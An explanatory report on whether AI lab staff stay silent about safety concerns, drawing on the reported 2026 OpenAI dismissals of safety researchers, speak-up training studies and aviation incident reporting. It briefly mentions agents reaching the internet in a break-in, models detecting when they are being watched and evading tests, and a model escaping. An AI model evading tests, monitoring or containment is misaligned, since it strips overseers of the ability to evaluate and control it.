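Older evidence covers how worried staff are, not whether they hold back their concerns. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, described a report commissioned by the US government whose co-author said the level of concern was hard to overstate. The report is good evidence that staff had concerns, but weaker evidence that they were withholding them at work, since someone may complain to an outside researcher about a problem that management has already heard about.

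Asking leaders instead would probably overestimate how comfortable staff are raising concerns. In a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at ordinary companies, 90% of the executives believed that staff were comfortable raising concerns about AI, according to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*. Yet more than a third of the employees surveyed admitted to putting confidential company information into public AI tools, and 16% were using AI systems their employer had banned. Staff who break such rules have a reason not to report any problems that result.

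### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on AI safety. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's safety and security committee. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had acted within the company's norms. The table combines the letter with what each of them posted online.

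| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied whether people can monitor a model's reasoning; technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | Tested whether models behave as intended; worked with other companies on keeping models monitorable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He shared no intellectual property, removed sensitive details and checked with his managers |
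| Wang | Co-led a programme that sets out the argument for a model being safe | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

The three also denied being the source for a 1 September article in The Information about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They had a plausible reason not to leak the information, because they were trying to get several companies to agree on limits for models whose reasoning people cannot read. They wrote that the article had undermined this work.

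OpenAI has not published its specific reasons for firing the three safety researchers. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once. On 9 October the company wrote that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied retaliation, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Two days earlier a research leader had written in a memo to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

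It is hard to tell how much the researchers' contact with METR contributed to their dismissals. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. But it told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of its case against them. Korbak's account also suggests this. METR declined to comment. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned how OpenAI builds its infrastructure, which a company could reasonably want to protect regardless of who received it.

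Both sides could be telling the truth as they understand it. Korbak may have followed the norms he saw around him, and OpenAI may have found messages that broke a written rule. Korbak says that OpenAI gave him its reason only in conversation, without details of what he had said or when, so he has no document for outsiders to examine. Wang's case should be easier to check, because a request to the IT department and a message to an executive normally leave records. Neither side appears to have released any such records.

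Congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, knew of no law that protects disclosures to a private safety organisation, and he thought there probably should not be one. He added that this did not settle whether the dismissals were right.

The word "whistleblower" also fits the researchers' own account poorly, because they do not claim to have exposed wrongdoing. They say that they did ordinary work with outsiders, that their managers knew about it, and that OpenAI later treated it as misconduct. If their account is accurate, the case is most alarming for colleagues who never thought they were taking a risk.

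### Did the dismissals silence other staff?

Korbak and colleagues wrote that communications about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work in ways that had been normal until the week before. If people can now be dismissed for conduct that was normal last month, they argued, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They also described rumours inside the company, including one about a memo to the board that OpenAI had never raised with them.

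AI lab staff may plausibly be holding back safety concerns, since chilling effects arise when a rule is unclear and mistakes have serious consequences. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the company was writing the policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. A policy may state clearly that staff must protect sensitive information and still leave an investigator unsure whether a particular log is sensitive. The consequences of a mistake were easier to see. Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

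Suppose the engineer's lab asks her to help an outside evaluator, and she wants to tell the evaluator about her log. As before, the report is worth 10 to her and her expected loss from making it is 6. After colleagues lose their jobs over outside contact, she thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that somebody will later judge her message a breach, and a one-in-two chance that she would then be punished. This raises *p* by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, from 0.02 to 0.045. Her expected loss becomes 0.045 × 200 + 2 = 11, which is more than the report is worth to her, so she doesn't mention the log.

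The engineer's calculation is the same even if the company had good grounds for the dismissals, because she cannot tell how her own message differs from what her colleagues did unless the company describes the forbidden conduct precisely. An employer may need to keep a personnel case private because of the people involved or a possible lawsuit, but it can still publish a list of what staff may send to an approved evaluator without asking permission.

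The researchers asked OpenAI for a clear account of how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company said it agreed with their recommendations, but it does not appear to have published any new rules on outside contact by early December 2026. It may have issued some internally. Anthropic avoided part of the problem in its own investigation by explicitly allowing staff to share confidential information with METR.

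The gap will matter more as outsiders spend more time inside the labs. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the whole case as a dispute about how staff may work with outside evaluators. Evaluators with this access will have many informal conversations with staff, and staff who are afraid of those conversations will tell them only what the company has approved.

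The dismissals are less certain to stop anyone from warning a manager. Colleagues who believe OpenAI's account would conclude that internal reports are still safe, while those who believe Wang's would conclude that raising concerns is itself dangerous, because Wang wrote that anyone who did so "could be next". Which account employees believe probably depends on how much they already trusted the company.

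The public evidence on whether staff became quieter is mostly testimony from people who had lost their jobs, wanted to restore their reputations and no longer saw what happened inside the company each day. They had also worked closely with the colleagues they described and may well have heard from them directly. Their testimony is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show how many people withheld concerns or what those concerns were.

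In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, Fortune (2024) reported. By contrast, the letter from Korbak and colleagues described a culture in which staff could disagree openly until October 2026. Both accounts could be true, since Kokotajlo was talking about publication two years earlier and the letter mainly concerns discussion inside the company and with approved outsiders. The culture may also have improved in between. Either way, accounts from a few former employees can't establish what the whole company was like.

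OpenAI also had a written policy on raising concerns. In January 2026, AIWI called it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. As far as outsiders know, the policy was still in place when three of the people it was meant to protect wrote that their colleagues were afraid.

### Staff who criticise the labs openly

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, staff across the leading labs signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The more than 1,300 signatories asked for tools that would make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 OpenAI employees, about three in ten of the signatories.

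In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were locked in a race because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He urged other researchers to consider whether to keep working quietly or call for different conditions. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

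Two people who still worked at Anthropic then agreed with parts of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on course to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

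Few companies have senior staff who say such things in public about their main product. Hubinger apparently kept the job, since The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) still gave the same job title in late November. Colleagues at Anthropic could conclude that blunt public statements are safe there, at least for a team leader. At OpenAI, researcher Daniel Selsam warned in September that models increasingly detect when people are watching them, which makes tests of their behaviour less reliable.

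All of these statements came before the October dismissals became public. They are strong evidence that many staff felt able to speak during the summer, but they cannot show whether OpenAI's staff became more careful afterwards.

The best later evidence is an Axios article of 24 November, which The New Voice of Ukraine summarises. Axios interviewed more than 20 people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. They described a split between researchers and executives over how fast to develop AI and whether people can keep control of it. Some wanted to pause training new models, and they worried mainly about models the companies had not released.

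A split in internal discussions implies that some researchers had told their leaders what they thought, so the article is evidence against complete silence. It does not rule out fear, because people may speak to a reporter either because they feel confident or because they have given up on their managers. If insiders became less willing to be named after October, that would fit a chilling effect, but one article is not enough to establish such a shift.

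### How public protest can coexist with private silence

Someone can sign a petition about the whole industry and still withhold a concern about a colleague's work. The engineer might have signed Pacing the Frontier in July and said nothing about her log in August. She could sign the petition without accusing anyone in particular or revealing confidential information, but reporting the log would reflect badly on whoever built the sandbox and could delay her own team's launch.

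Signing with hundreds of others is also safer than reporting alone, partly because a lab could not easily fire them all. Suppose a hostile lab punishes one in ten people who report a problem. If the harm from a penalty is 200 and the effort of reporting is 2, the engineer's expected loss from reporting is 0.1 × 200 + 2 = 22. If the same lab punished four of 394 signatories to deter others, her chance of being one of them would be about 0.01, and her expected loss from signing would be about 2, plus the few minutes it took.

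Many leaders had also said similar things. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing towards AI that builds its own successors was risky, and that he favoured voluntary steps to slow down. After Hubinger's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for the industry to slow down. Agreeing with the chief scientist about the speed of AI development doesn't show that an employee would contradict him about a test result. Staff at these companies may even find it easier to raise the risk of extinction than to criticise a badly designed evaluation.

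Staff who protest publicly may face less risk than those who stay silent. Hubinger and Marks lead teams and could presumably find other jobs easily. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which may be true, but senior staff can also voice concern at less risk. Coxon was leaving, so Anthropic could no longer threaten him with dismissal. A new engineer on a work visa has far more to lose, including unvested shares that may now be worth a great deal, since Anthropic had a record stock market debut in the autumn and OpenAI was preparing its own.

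The combination is also less surprising because Sherf and colleagues found that voice and silence are almost independent. A lab with loud public arguments about the future of AI may have many unreported logs or very few.

Open protest could still lead more staff to raise concerns they would otherwise keep to themselves. Employees who see 394 signatures know that others share their worry. Penney's account of chilling predicts that people copy what their colleagues do, so staff might then find it easier to raise a specific problem. Dismissals that look like punishment could have the opposite effect. The labs saw both open protest and such dismissals within about three months, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

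### How to measure silence

To measure the share of safety concerns that staff withhold, a lab needs to know how many concerns they had as well as how many they reported. Suppose staff have 400 concerns in one quarter and report 300, and so withhold 25%. The next quarter they have 300 concerns and report 240. A lab that counts only reports would see a fall of a fifth and could easily think staff were holding back more, when the share they withhold has dropped to 20%.

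An anonymous staff survey is the obvious way to find the missing number. A useful question would cover a single subject over a short period, such as whether respondents saw a model do something that worried them in the past three months. Those who answer yes could then say whether they told anyone, whom they told, and what happened. Those who told nobody could say whether they were afraid, thought reporting would be useless, had weak evidence, or assumed somebody else would report it, since each reason calls for a different remedy. Movchan's question was not limited to a short period or a single subject, and it did not ask whether people reported their concerns or why they stayed silent.

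Many staff will not trust a promise of anonymity from their employer, especially one whose security team looks for leakers. A technique called randomised response gives them protection that does not depend on trust. Each person privately flips a coin before answering "did you withhold a safety concern this quarter?" If it lands heads, they answer yes whatever the truth is. If it lands tails, they answer honestly. A yes therefore proves nothing about the person who gave it. About half of the respondents will say yes because of the coin, so if *y* is the share of yes answers, the true share is about

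(*y* − 0.5) ÷ 0.5

If 65% say yes, the estimate is (0.65 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 30%. The protection makes the result less precise. With 400 respondents, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, compared with about four and a half for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. A large lab could accept that, but a team of ten could not use the method.

Surveys rely on people noticing and remembering their concerns. A lab could test behaviour more directly by planting harmless but suspicious entries in some logs and counting how many of the people who opened them made a report. If staff opened 40 planted logs and reported 25, then people withheld a concern in at most 15 cases, or 37.5%. The true share would be lower, because some readers would have missed the entry or judged it harmless. But staff might resent being tested, and after a few tests an engineer could mistake a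 model's real escape for a drill. The lab would at least have to promise never to identify individuals.

Real incidents allow a similar test without deception. When an automated monitor or an outside company discovers a problem, the lab can look up which employees had already opened the relevant records, promise not to punish silence, and ask whether they noticed anything and whom they told. This avoids much of the selection bias in public cases, because the problem came to light whether or not an employee spoke. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in omits this information about the team that saw agents reach the internet in May.

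Labs already hold figures that would also help. The share of reports made anonymously, which is among the figures AIWI's campaign asks labs to publish, would be especially useful for detecting fear. If that share doubled after a dismissal while the total number of reports stayed the same, staff would still be reporting but would apparently have become more afraid to give their names. The share of respondents to AIWI's own survey who decline to name their employer could serve the same purpose, much as hidden job titles did in the study of Glassdoor reviews.

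To learn whether the October dismissals silenced anyone, OpenAI would need to know what share of staff withheld a concern before and after them, and would need a comparison group. Staff who work with outside evaluators should have reacted most. Suppose the share rose from 20% to 35% among them and from 20% to 23% among other staff. The difference, 15 − 3 = 12 percentage points, would be a reasonable first estimate of the extra silence among staff with outside contacts, provided nothing else had changed for them at the same time. This estimate would miss any silence the dismissals caused equally in both groups, so OpenAI would also need figures from another lab. OpenAI may have suitable answers in its past staff surveys. If it never asked the question before October, it can no longer take a baseline for these dismissals, but any lab could start collecting one before the next dispute.

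## Can leaders' behaviour and training get people to speak up?

Leaders can make their teams feel somewhat safer about speaking up, and six weeks of better one-to-one meetings can be enough. There is much less evidence that feeling safer leads staff to report problems they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Training courses have had mixed results, and a randomised trial with practising anaesthetists found no clear gain.

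### Feeling safe, speaking up and fixing the problem

Researchers measure four different outcomes: whether people feel safe, whether they intend to speak, whether they speak, and whether anyone fixes the problem. Improving one doesn't necessarily improve the next. The engineer could feel entirely safe with her manager and still not mention her log. She could decide to mention it, then lose her nerve in the meeting. Or she could mention it and find that nobody investigates.

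The last step, fixing the problems staff report, can matter most. Suppose staff notice 100 problems and report 40, and managers fix 30% of those, which is 12. If a course raised reports from 40 to 50, managers would fix 15 at the same rate. If managers instead fixed 60% of the original 40, they would fix 24.

*Interventions promoting employee “speaking-up” within healthcare workplaces* (Jones, Blake and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 34 studies. The vast majority measured people's perceptions, or what they said in classrooms and simulated wards. Few recorded what staff said while treating real patients.

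### Better one-to-one meetings

The strongest evidence about leaders comes from a field experiment at Novartis-Sandoz, then the generic-drugs division of Novartis. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) tested whether managers could raise psychological safety by changing how they met with their staff. *Managing Culture* (Fernández Castro, 2025), a doctoral dissertation by one of the three researchers, describes the trial in detail.

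The researchers randomly assigned 684 teams to three groups in September 2021. Managers in two of the groups received a one-page guide, three reminders over six weeks and an email from the company's leadership about regular one-to-one meetings. One group's guide had instructions to ask about each person's needs and aspirations and to listen with empathy. The other group's guide had instructions to find out what was getting in the way of each person's work and remove it. Managers in the third group heard only that a study of meeting habits was under way.

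The researchers then compared staff surveys from before and after for 544 of the teams, which had 4,349 employees. Teams whose managers had the guide on personal needs scored 1.7 points higher on psychological safety than the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. That is 14% of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move a team from the 50th percentile to the 56th. The guide on tasks raised the score by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two guides' effects is about as large as the uncertainty in either estimate, so the trial can't show that one guide is better than the other.

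Many teams had little room to improve, because the average score was already about 83. Among the third of teams that had felt least safe, the guide on personal needs raised the score by 4.9 points. It also raised scores by 3.1 points on teams with junior managers, compared with 0.2 points on teams with senior ones. In the middle third, the guide on tasks seemed to work better, with a gain of 2.9 points. The researchers suggest that managers of wary teams should first show an interest in people and address obstacles in the work later. This is plausible, but these comparisons were exploratory, and splitting a sample several ways often produces a large effect somewhere by chance.

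It is also unclear why the meetings helped. Calendar records for 144 teams suggest that the guide on personal needs led managers to meet each employee about 1.8 times a month instead of 1.4. But in a separate survey, employees in that group were not significantly more likely to say they had discussed personal matters. Managers may have made people feel safer simply by spending more time with them.

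Copying this programme probably wouldn't remove the fear of punishment at a lab. The team survey asked whether people felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues and whether their team valued different perspectives. Neither guide made a detectable difference in a second survey, which asked whether people felt free to speak their minds without fear of negative consequences. That survey was about the whole company, whose actions a manager can't guarantee. The engineer might trust her manager completely and still fear for her shares, because he doesn't control them.

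The trial also cannot show whether the gain lasted, because Novartis-Sandoz began sharing the findings with all its staff in January 2022. This ended the comparison between teams with and without a guide.

### Asking for criticism and sharing it

Coutifaris and Grant (2021), in *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, followed teams for longer. They compared two ways for leaders to show that they are open to criticism: asking for it, and telling the team about criticism they have already received. In the first of three studies, board members rated top management teams as psychologically safer when the chief executive did more of either.

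The correlation between chief executives' openness and their teams' psychological safety could have arisen because safe teams make it easier to be open. Coutifaris and Grant therefore ran a field experiment in which they randomly assigned leaders to ask for feedback or to share criticism they had received. Sharing criticism improved the team's psychological safety one year later, but asking for feedback did not.

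The researchers interviewed leaders and employees two years after the experiment to find out why. Leaders who asked for feedback made themselves vulnerable at first, but some became defensive or didn't act on it, and the openness faded. Leaders who shared criticism had in effect promised publicly to keep doing so. Their employees became more open in return and gave feedback that was easier to act on, and the leaders became more accountable for acting on it.

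The interviews suggest that futility explains part of the difference. An employee who answers a request for criticism and sees nothing change has some reason to think answering was a waste of time. A leader who doesn't intend to act on criticism might do better not to ask for it. A leader who shares criticism they have received, without taking offence, also gives employees a reason to doubt the unspoken belief that bosses take criticism personally.

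In many companies, leaders receive criticism only in private. Notre Dame Center for Ethical Leadership's *Should you be forthcoming about your shortcomings?* objects that this seems to imply that leaders should be ashamed of being criticised. The research director at the engineer's lab joked about a colleague's false alarm in front of the whole department. He could tell the department that somebody had since warned him that the joke would discourage the next person from holding up a launch, and that they were right. According to Coutifaris and Grant, this kind of openness does not damage a leader's reputation for competence.

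The experiment measured how safe people felt, not how much they spoke up. The interviews give some reason to think they also spoke up more, but people describing a change two years later may remember it as more clear-cut than it was.

### Thanking people in public

Another experiment in Fernández Castro's dissertation, in the lending division of a large Ugandan bank, measured actual behaviour, although the behaviour was helping colleagues, not raising concerns. Employees and their supervisors identified the most helpful colleagues, and the bank publicly recognised the top 20% at a branch meeting in a randomly chosen half of 78 branches.

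Two months later, employees in those branches were 21% more likely to volunteer their expertise to colleagues than employees elsewhere, and after six months they were 25% more likely. Employees who had not received an award changed about as much as those who had. The award raised volunteering by 30% when employees knew that top managers would see their choice, but it made almost no difference when the researchers told employees that their choice would stay private, with 44% volunteering in branches with the award and 43% in the others.

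A lab might get a similar effect by publicly thanking staff who raise problems, including those whose alarms turn out to be false. This would give colleagues a reason to doubt that speaking up damages a career. The comparison is loose, because colleagues usually welcome help but may resent a warning. Public thanks would probably not encourage anonymous reports, since people at the bank responded to what others would think of them. A lab would have to ask staff before thanking them publicly, because some would rather nobody knew they had reported a problem.

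### Training people to speak up

Many organisations train staff to speak up instead of trying to change how managers behave. The usual course explains why speaking up matters, teaches wording for raising a concern and has people practise it in role play. Medical schools and hospitals have tested such courses most often, because they can stage an emergency with actors and record whether anyone objects.

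Raemer and colleagues ran one of the more demanding tests, *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016). They put 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions through a simulated operation. Thirty-five took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before the simulation, and the other 36 took it afterwards. According to the trial's registration, Mass General Brigham's *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*, the second group had a lesson on resuscitation first, so both groups had a class before the simulation. During the simulation, a surgeon fell asleep, a nurse switched on a speakerphone when she shouldn't have, and a fellow anaesthetist ordered the wrong treatment for air in the patient's veins.

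The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any of the three events. O'Donovan and McAuliffe, in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (2020), report that only 25% of participants spoke up to the fellow anaesthetist. The participants were experienced doctors facing an error in their own specialty, and the patient was a dummy.

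The result rules out a dramatic improvement, but a trial of this size could easily have missed a moderate one that would still be useful. If 25% of the untrained group spoke up, about 57% of the trained group would have had to speak up to give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The participants' explanations may be more informative than the comparison. When Raemer and colleagues asked what had held them back, they commonly cited uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and the reaction they expected. Knowing what words to use helps little with any of these. Participants also said that a second opinion made it easier to speak. In an AI lab, an engineer with a puzzling log might gain more from a colleague who will look at it with her than from an hour of role play.

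Other trials have had better results. In an earlier simulation with anaesthetists, which O'Donovan and McAuliffe also describe, Pian-Smith and colleagues found that participants spoke up more after a workshop. However, they had told participants to expect chances to practise, and people who know that a test is about speaking up have a reason to do so. Jones and colleagues report a randomised trial by Weiss and colleagues in which nurses and junior doctors in anaesthesia were more likely to speak up after assertiveness training than after ordinary teamwork training. *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up in cases of medical errors* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023) combined 11 studies and found a significant improvement in nurses' behaviour. Courses needed a clear structure, several teaching methods and enough time.

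The trained nurses apparently spoke up more, but Chen and colleagues found no significant improvement in their attitudes or confidence. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a study of interns with the opposite result. In the course, senior doctors talked on video about times when they had struggled to assert themselves as interns. Interns who had taken it had more positive attitudes to challenging seniors than interns who had not yet taken it, but they did no better in exercises with actors. A lab that surveyed its staff's attitudes after a course could therefore overestimate or underestimate how likely they were to speak up.

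People can also become more willing to speak up without feeling safer. *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, a review of research in operating theatres, describes a randomised trial in which 54 Swiss staff practised hygiene rules in a simulation and 31 watched a video. Neither group felt significantly safer afterwards, but the simulation group reported more willingness to speak up. Being willing to speak up does not guarantee that people will. In *Development and Evaluation of a “Speak-Up” Program for Patient Safety*, 28 nursing students trained in virtual reality and 28 did not. The two groups' speaking-up scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and 23 of the 28 trained students stayed silent in one of the test scenarios.

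A recent trial outside medicine used a longer course. Kobayashi (2025), in *Effectiveness of a Group-Based Psychological Safety Intervention to Prevent Workplace Bullying*, randomly assigned departments of a Japanese pharmaceutical plant to a three-hour session or a waiting list. Psychologists taught 156 employees to cope with stressful encounters and to state their views clearly, for example when making a difficult request. Over the following months, psychological safety rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation, both with supervisors and within teams, and employees became more inclined to consult others about problems.

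This is a promising result for a single afternoon's course, but it relies on employees' reports about themselves, and they knew whether they had taken the course. The plant had only 14 departments to divide between the groups, so an unrelated change in one or two could have affected the comparison. The plant had also trained all its managers beforehand in controlling anger and leading with empathy. Employees whose managers lacked that training might have tried their new skills once and regretted it.

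### Why the reviews are disappointing

The reviews do not clearly show that training works. O'Donovan and McAuliffe found mixed results across 14 programmes in healthcare and few objective measures of success. Most of the 34 studies that Jones and colleagues reviewed were inconclusive, often because one part of a programme worked and another did not. Lainidi, Kheddache Jendeby and colleagues (2023), in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, say such programmes have had disappointing outcomes because the professional culture does not support them.

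Some of the individual studies show how this happens. In one, which Jones and colleagues describe, 25 medical practices set up the same kind of forum, where staff could safely raise problems. It failed at seven of them because a leader, usually the doctor or practice manager, refused to give up control of the agenda or suppressed criticism of the practice, and staff stopped trying.

Another programme taught medical students how to report mistreatment by their teachers and gave them an anonymous way to do it. The share who knew the procedures rose from 67% to almost 100%, and public humiliation became much less common, but fear of reprisal remained a major concern. An AI lab that sends every employee its policy on raising concerns should likewise expect staff to know where to report a problem but still be afraid to do so.

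Programmes in which leaders took part seem to work somewhat better. In one described by O'Donovan and McAuliffe, senior hospital staff recorded videos telling nurses that they were expected to speak up and would be supported. The nurses then discussed what stopped them from speaking up and wrote plans to address it. Their speaking-up scores improved significantly, while a comparison group's did not change. The researchers could not separate the effect of the videos from the effect of the discussions and plans.

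Leaders can also quickly undo such work. In a study of anaesthesia teams, members felt less safe when the person leading the discussion after a simulated emergency judged performance negatively. AI labs hold similar discussions after incidents. If a leader starts one by asking who left the network setting on, the person who noticed it was on may never say so.

### Who hears the concern

Surveys that compare different leaders cover real workplaces and thousands of people, but they are weaker evidence than experiments because staff who speak up a lot may make their leaders more open. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers at an American restaurant chain. Employees spoke up more when they saw their manager as open to ideas, and psychological safety helped explain why. A manager's openness was more consistently linked to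 speaking up than their ability to inspire people with a vision was. The link with openness was strongest among the best-performing employees, so an open manager may still hear too little from everyone else.

Rank also affects who feels safe speaking up. *Making It Safe* (Nembhard and Edmondson, 2006) studied 23 intensive care units for newborn babies. Staff in higher-status professions generally felt safer than others, but the gap was smaller where leaders invited and appreciated contributions from staff. Junior engineers may therefore benefit more than famous researchers when the head of an AI lab asks for their views.

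Even an employee who speaks freely may be talking to the wrong person. In *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (2013), Detert and colleagues studied 801 employees in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units were more effective when more ideas reached the unit's leader, who could act on them, and less effective when more ideas went to co-workers with little power to change anything. The causation could run the other way, because people in struggling units may complain more, although the researchers measured effectiveness later than voice. If the engineer's whole team discusses her log over lunch but nobody takes it to the manager, the lab will still release the model, even if the team has excellent psychological safety.

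### Safer teams and safer work

Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety and patient safety*, looked for studies that compared psychological safety with recorded outcomes such as errors, infections and injuries. They found nine, five of which reported a significant relationship, and could not draw a clear conclusion about whether teams that felt safer had better outcomes.

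Part of the difficulty is that error reports depend on both how many errors people make and how many they record. In two of the studies, teams with more psychological safety reported fewer errors. They may have made fewer, or they may have fixed mistakes among themselves without recording them. Elsewhere, a team that feels safe might report more errors because it hides fewer. If a lab's reports of model misbehaviour doubled after a leadership programme, the lab could not tell from the count alone whether its models were misbehaving more or its staff were reporting more of what they saw.

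One of the nine studies comes close to the engineer's situation. In it, 78 staff of an American radiotherapy department responded to five scenarios about a patient with a pacemaker, each nearer to disaster than the last. Staff who felt psychologically safer were more willing to report, but the difference this made was smallest for the mild early signs and grew as the event came closer to causing harm. The engineer's log is also a mild early sign, since it contains no evidence of harm to anyone. In the same department, doctors felt safest of all the professions but used the reporting system less than colleagues who felt less safe. This was a small study of a single department, but it suggests that feeling safe isn't enough to get staff to report ambiguous logs, and that they also have to know leaders want them.

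### Matching the programme to the reason for silence

The trials rarely measured why people had been silent, so they can't show directly which reason each programme removed. The matches below between programmes and reasons are inferences from what leaders or teachers did.

| What leaders do | Reason for silence it could weaken | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Hold regular one-to-ones about what staff need | Fear of the manager's reaction | Fear of penalties the manager does not control |
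| Tell the team about criticism they have received | The belief that bosses take criticism personally | Doubt that the lab would delay a release |
| Report back on what they did about each concern | Futility | Fear of being known as the person who raised it |
| Thank people publicly, even for false alarms | The belief that speaking up damages a career | Reluctance among people who want to stay anonymous |
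| Teach staff how to phrase a concern | The awkwardness of starting the conversation | Fear and futility, if managers behave as before |
| Offer a colleague who will look at unclear evidence | The belief that one needs solid data | Reluctance to go over the boss's head |

None of the trials above tested reporting back by itself. That is a serious gap, since employees often say they stay silent because speaking up seems pointless. Reporting back is the easiest of these measures for a lab to try, because a manager can reply to a report without any training.

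### What would differ at an AI lab

None of these experiments took place at an AI lab. The closest comparison is Novartis-Sandoz, where the participants were office-based and remote staff doing varied analytical work, mostly in drug development and sales. Probably few of them had as much of their wealth tied to their employer as some AI lab staff do.

Large personal stakes make leaders' reassurance less effective. In the earlier example with valuable shares and a work visa, the engineer expected to lose 22 by speaking, against a benefit of 10. If a more approachable manager led her to halve her estimate of the chance of a penalty (*p*) from 0.02 to 0.01, her expected loss would still be 0.01 × 1,000 + 2 = 12, and she would stay silent. She would speak only if she put *p* below 0.008.

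Her manager could also try to raise *q*, her estimate of the chance that a report would change something, which is now 0.1. It might rise if he showed her that odd logs reach the people who decide on releases and told her what became of the last few. Above 0.22 she would speak up, even with *p* unchanged. A manager has more control over what happens to a report than over the company's shares, so raising *q* may be the more realistic aim.

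The problems also differ in how obvious they are. An anaesthetist may not speak up about a sleeping surgeon but knows that something is wrong, whereas AI lab staff often have to decide whether they have seen a problem at all. A course built around obvious errors would give them little practice at that. A better exercise might have staff review real logs from past incidents, mixed with harmless ones, and decide which they would report. In the same exercise, managers could practise responding to a vague report from someone who can't explain what she saw.

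A lab could test any of these programmes by starting it in half its teams three months before the rest, so that every team would eventually take part. With 200 teams in two equal groups and surveys as precise as those at Novartis-Sandoz, researchers could reliably detect a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation, nearly twice what the guide on personal needs achieved. The lab would learn more by also recording behaviour, such as how many planted log entries staff report, how long their managers take to answer, and whether anybody then investigates.

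## Which reporting systems work where the work is dangerous and secret?

Aviation has the strongest record. For fifty years NASA has collected reports of flying mistakes and withheld the reporters' names from the agency that can punish them, and it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. American nuclear regulators can step in when plant staff are afraid to speak, even if nothing has gone wrong, though the problem kept coming back at one plant operator. Companies whose hotlines get more reports tend to face fewer lawsuits later. An AI lab would have to adapt these systems, because none was designed to protect anything like a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could copy to run the model.

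### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

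The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 but soon asked NASA to receive the reports instead. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences. According to its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it concluded that a third party would protect people's anonymity and so learn more from them. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976.

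NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's rules describe what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else fills in a form. A strip at the top holds the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the form within five working days. They pass reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and accident investigators, with the names still attached.
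3. If the report describes a hazard, the analysts may send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it.
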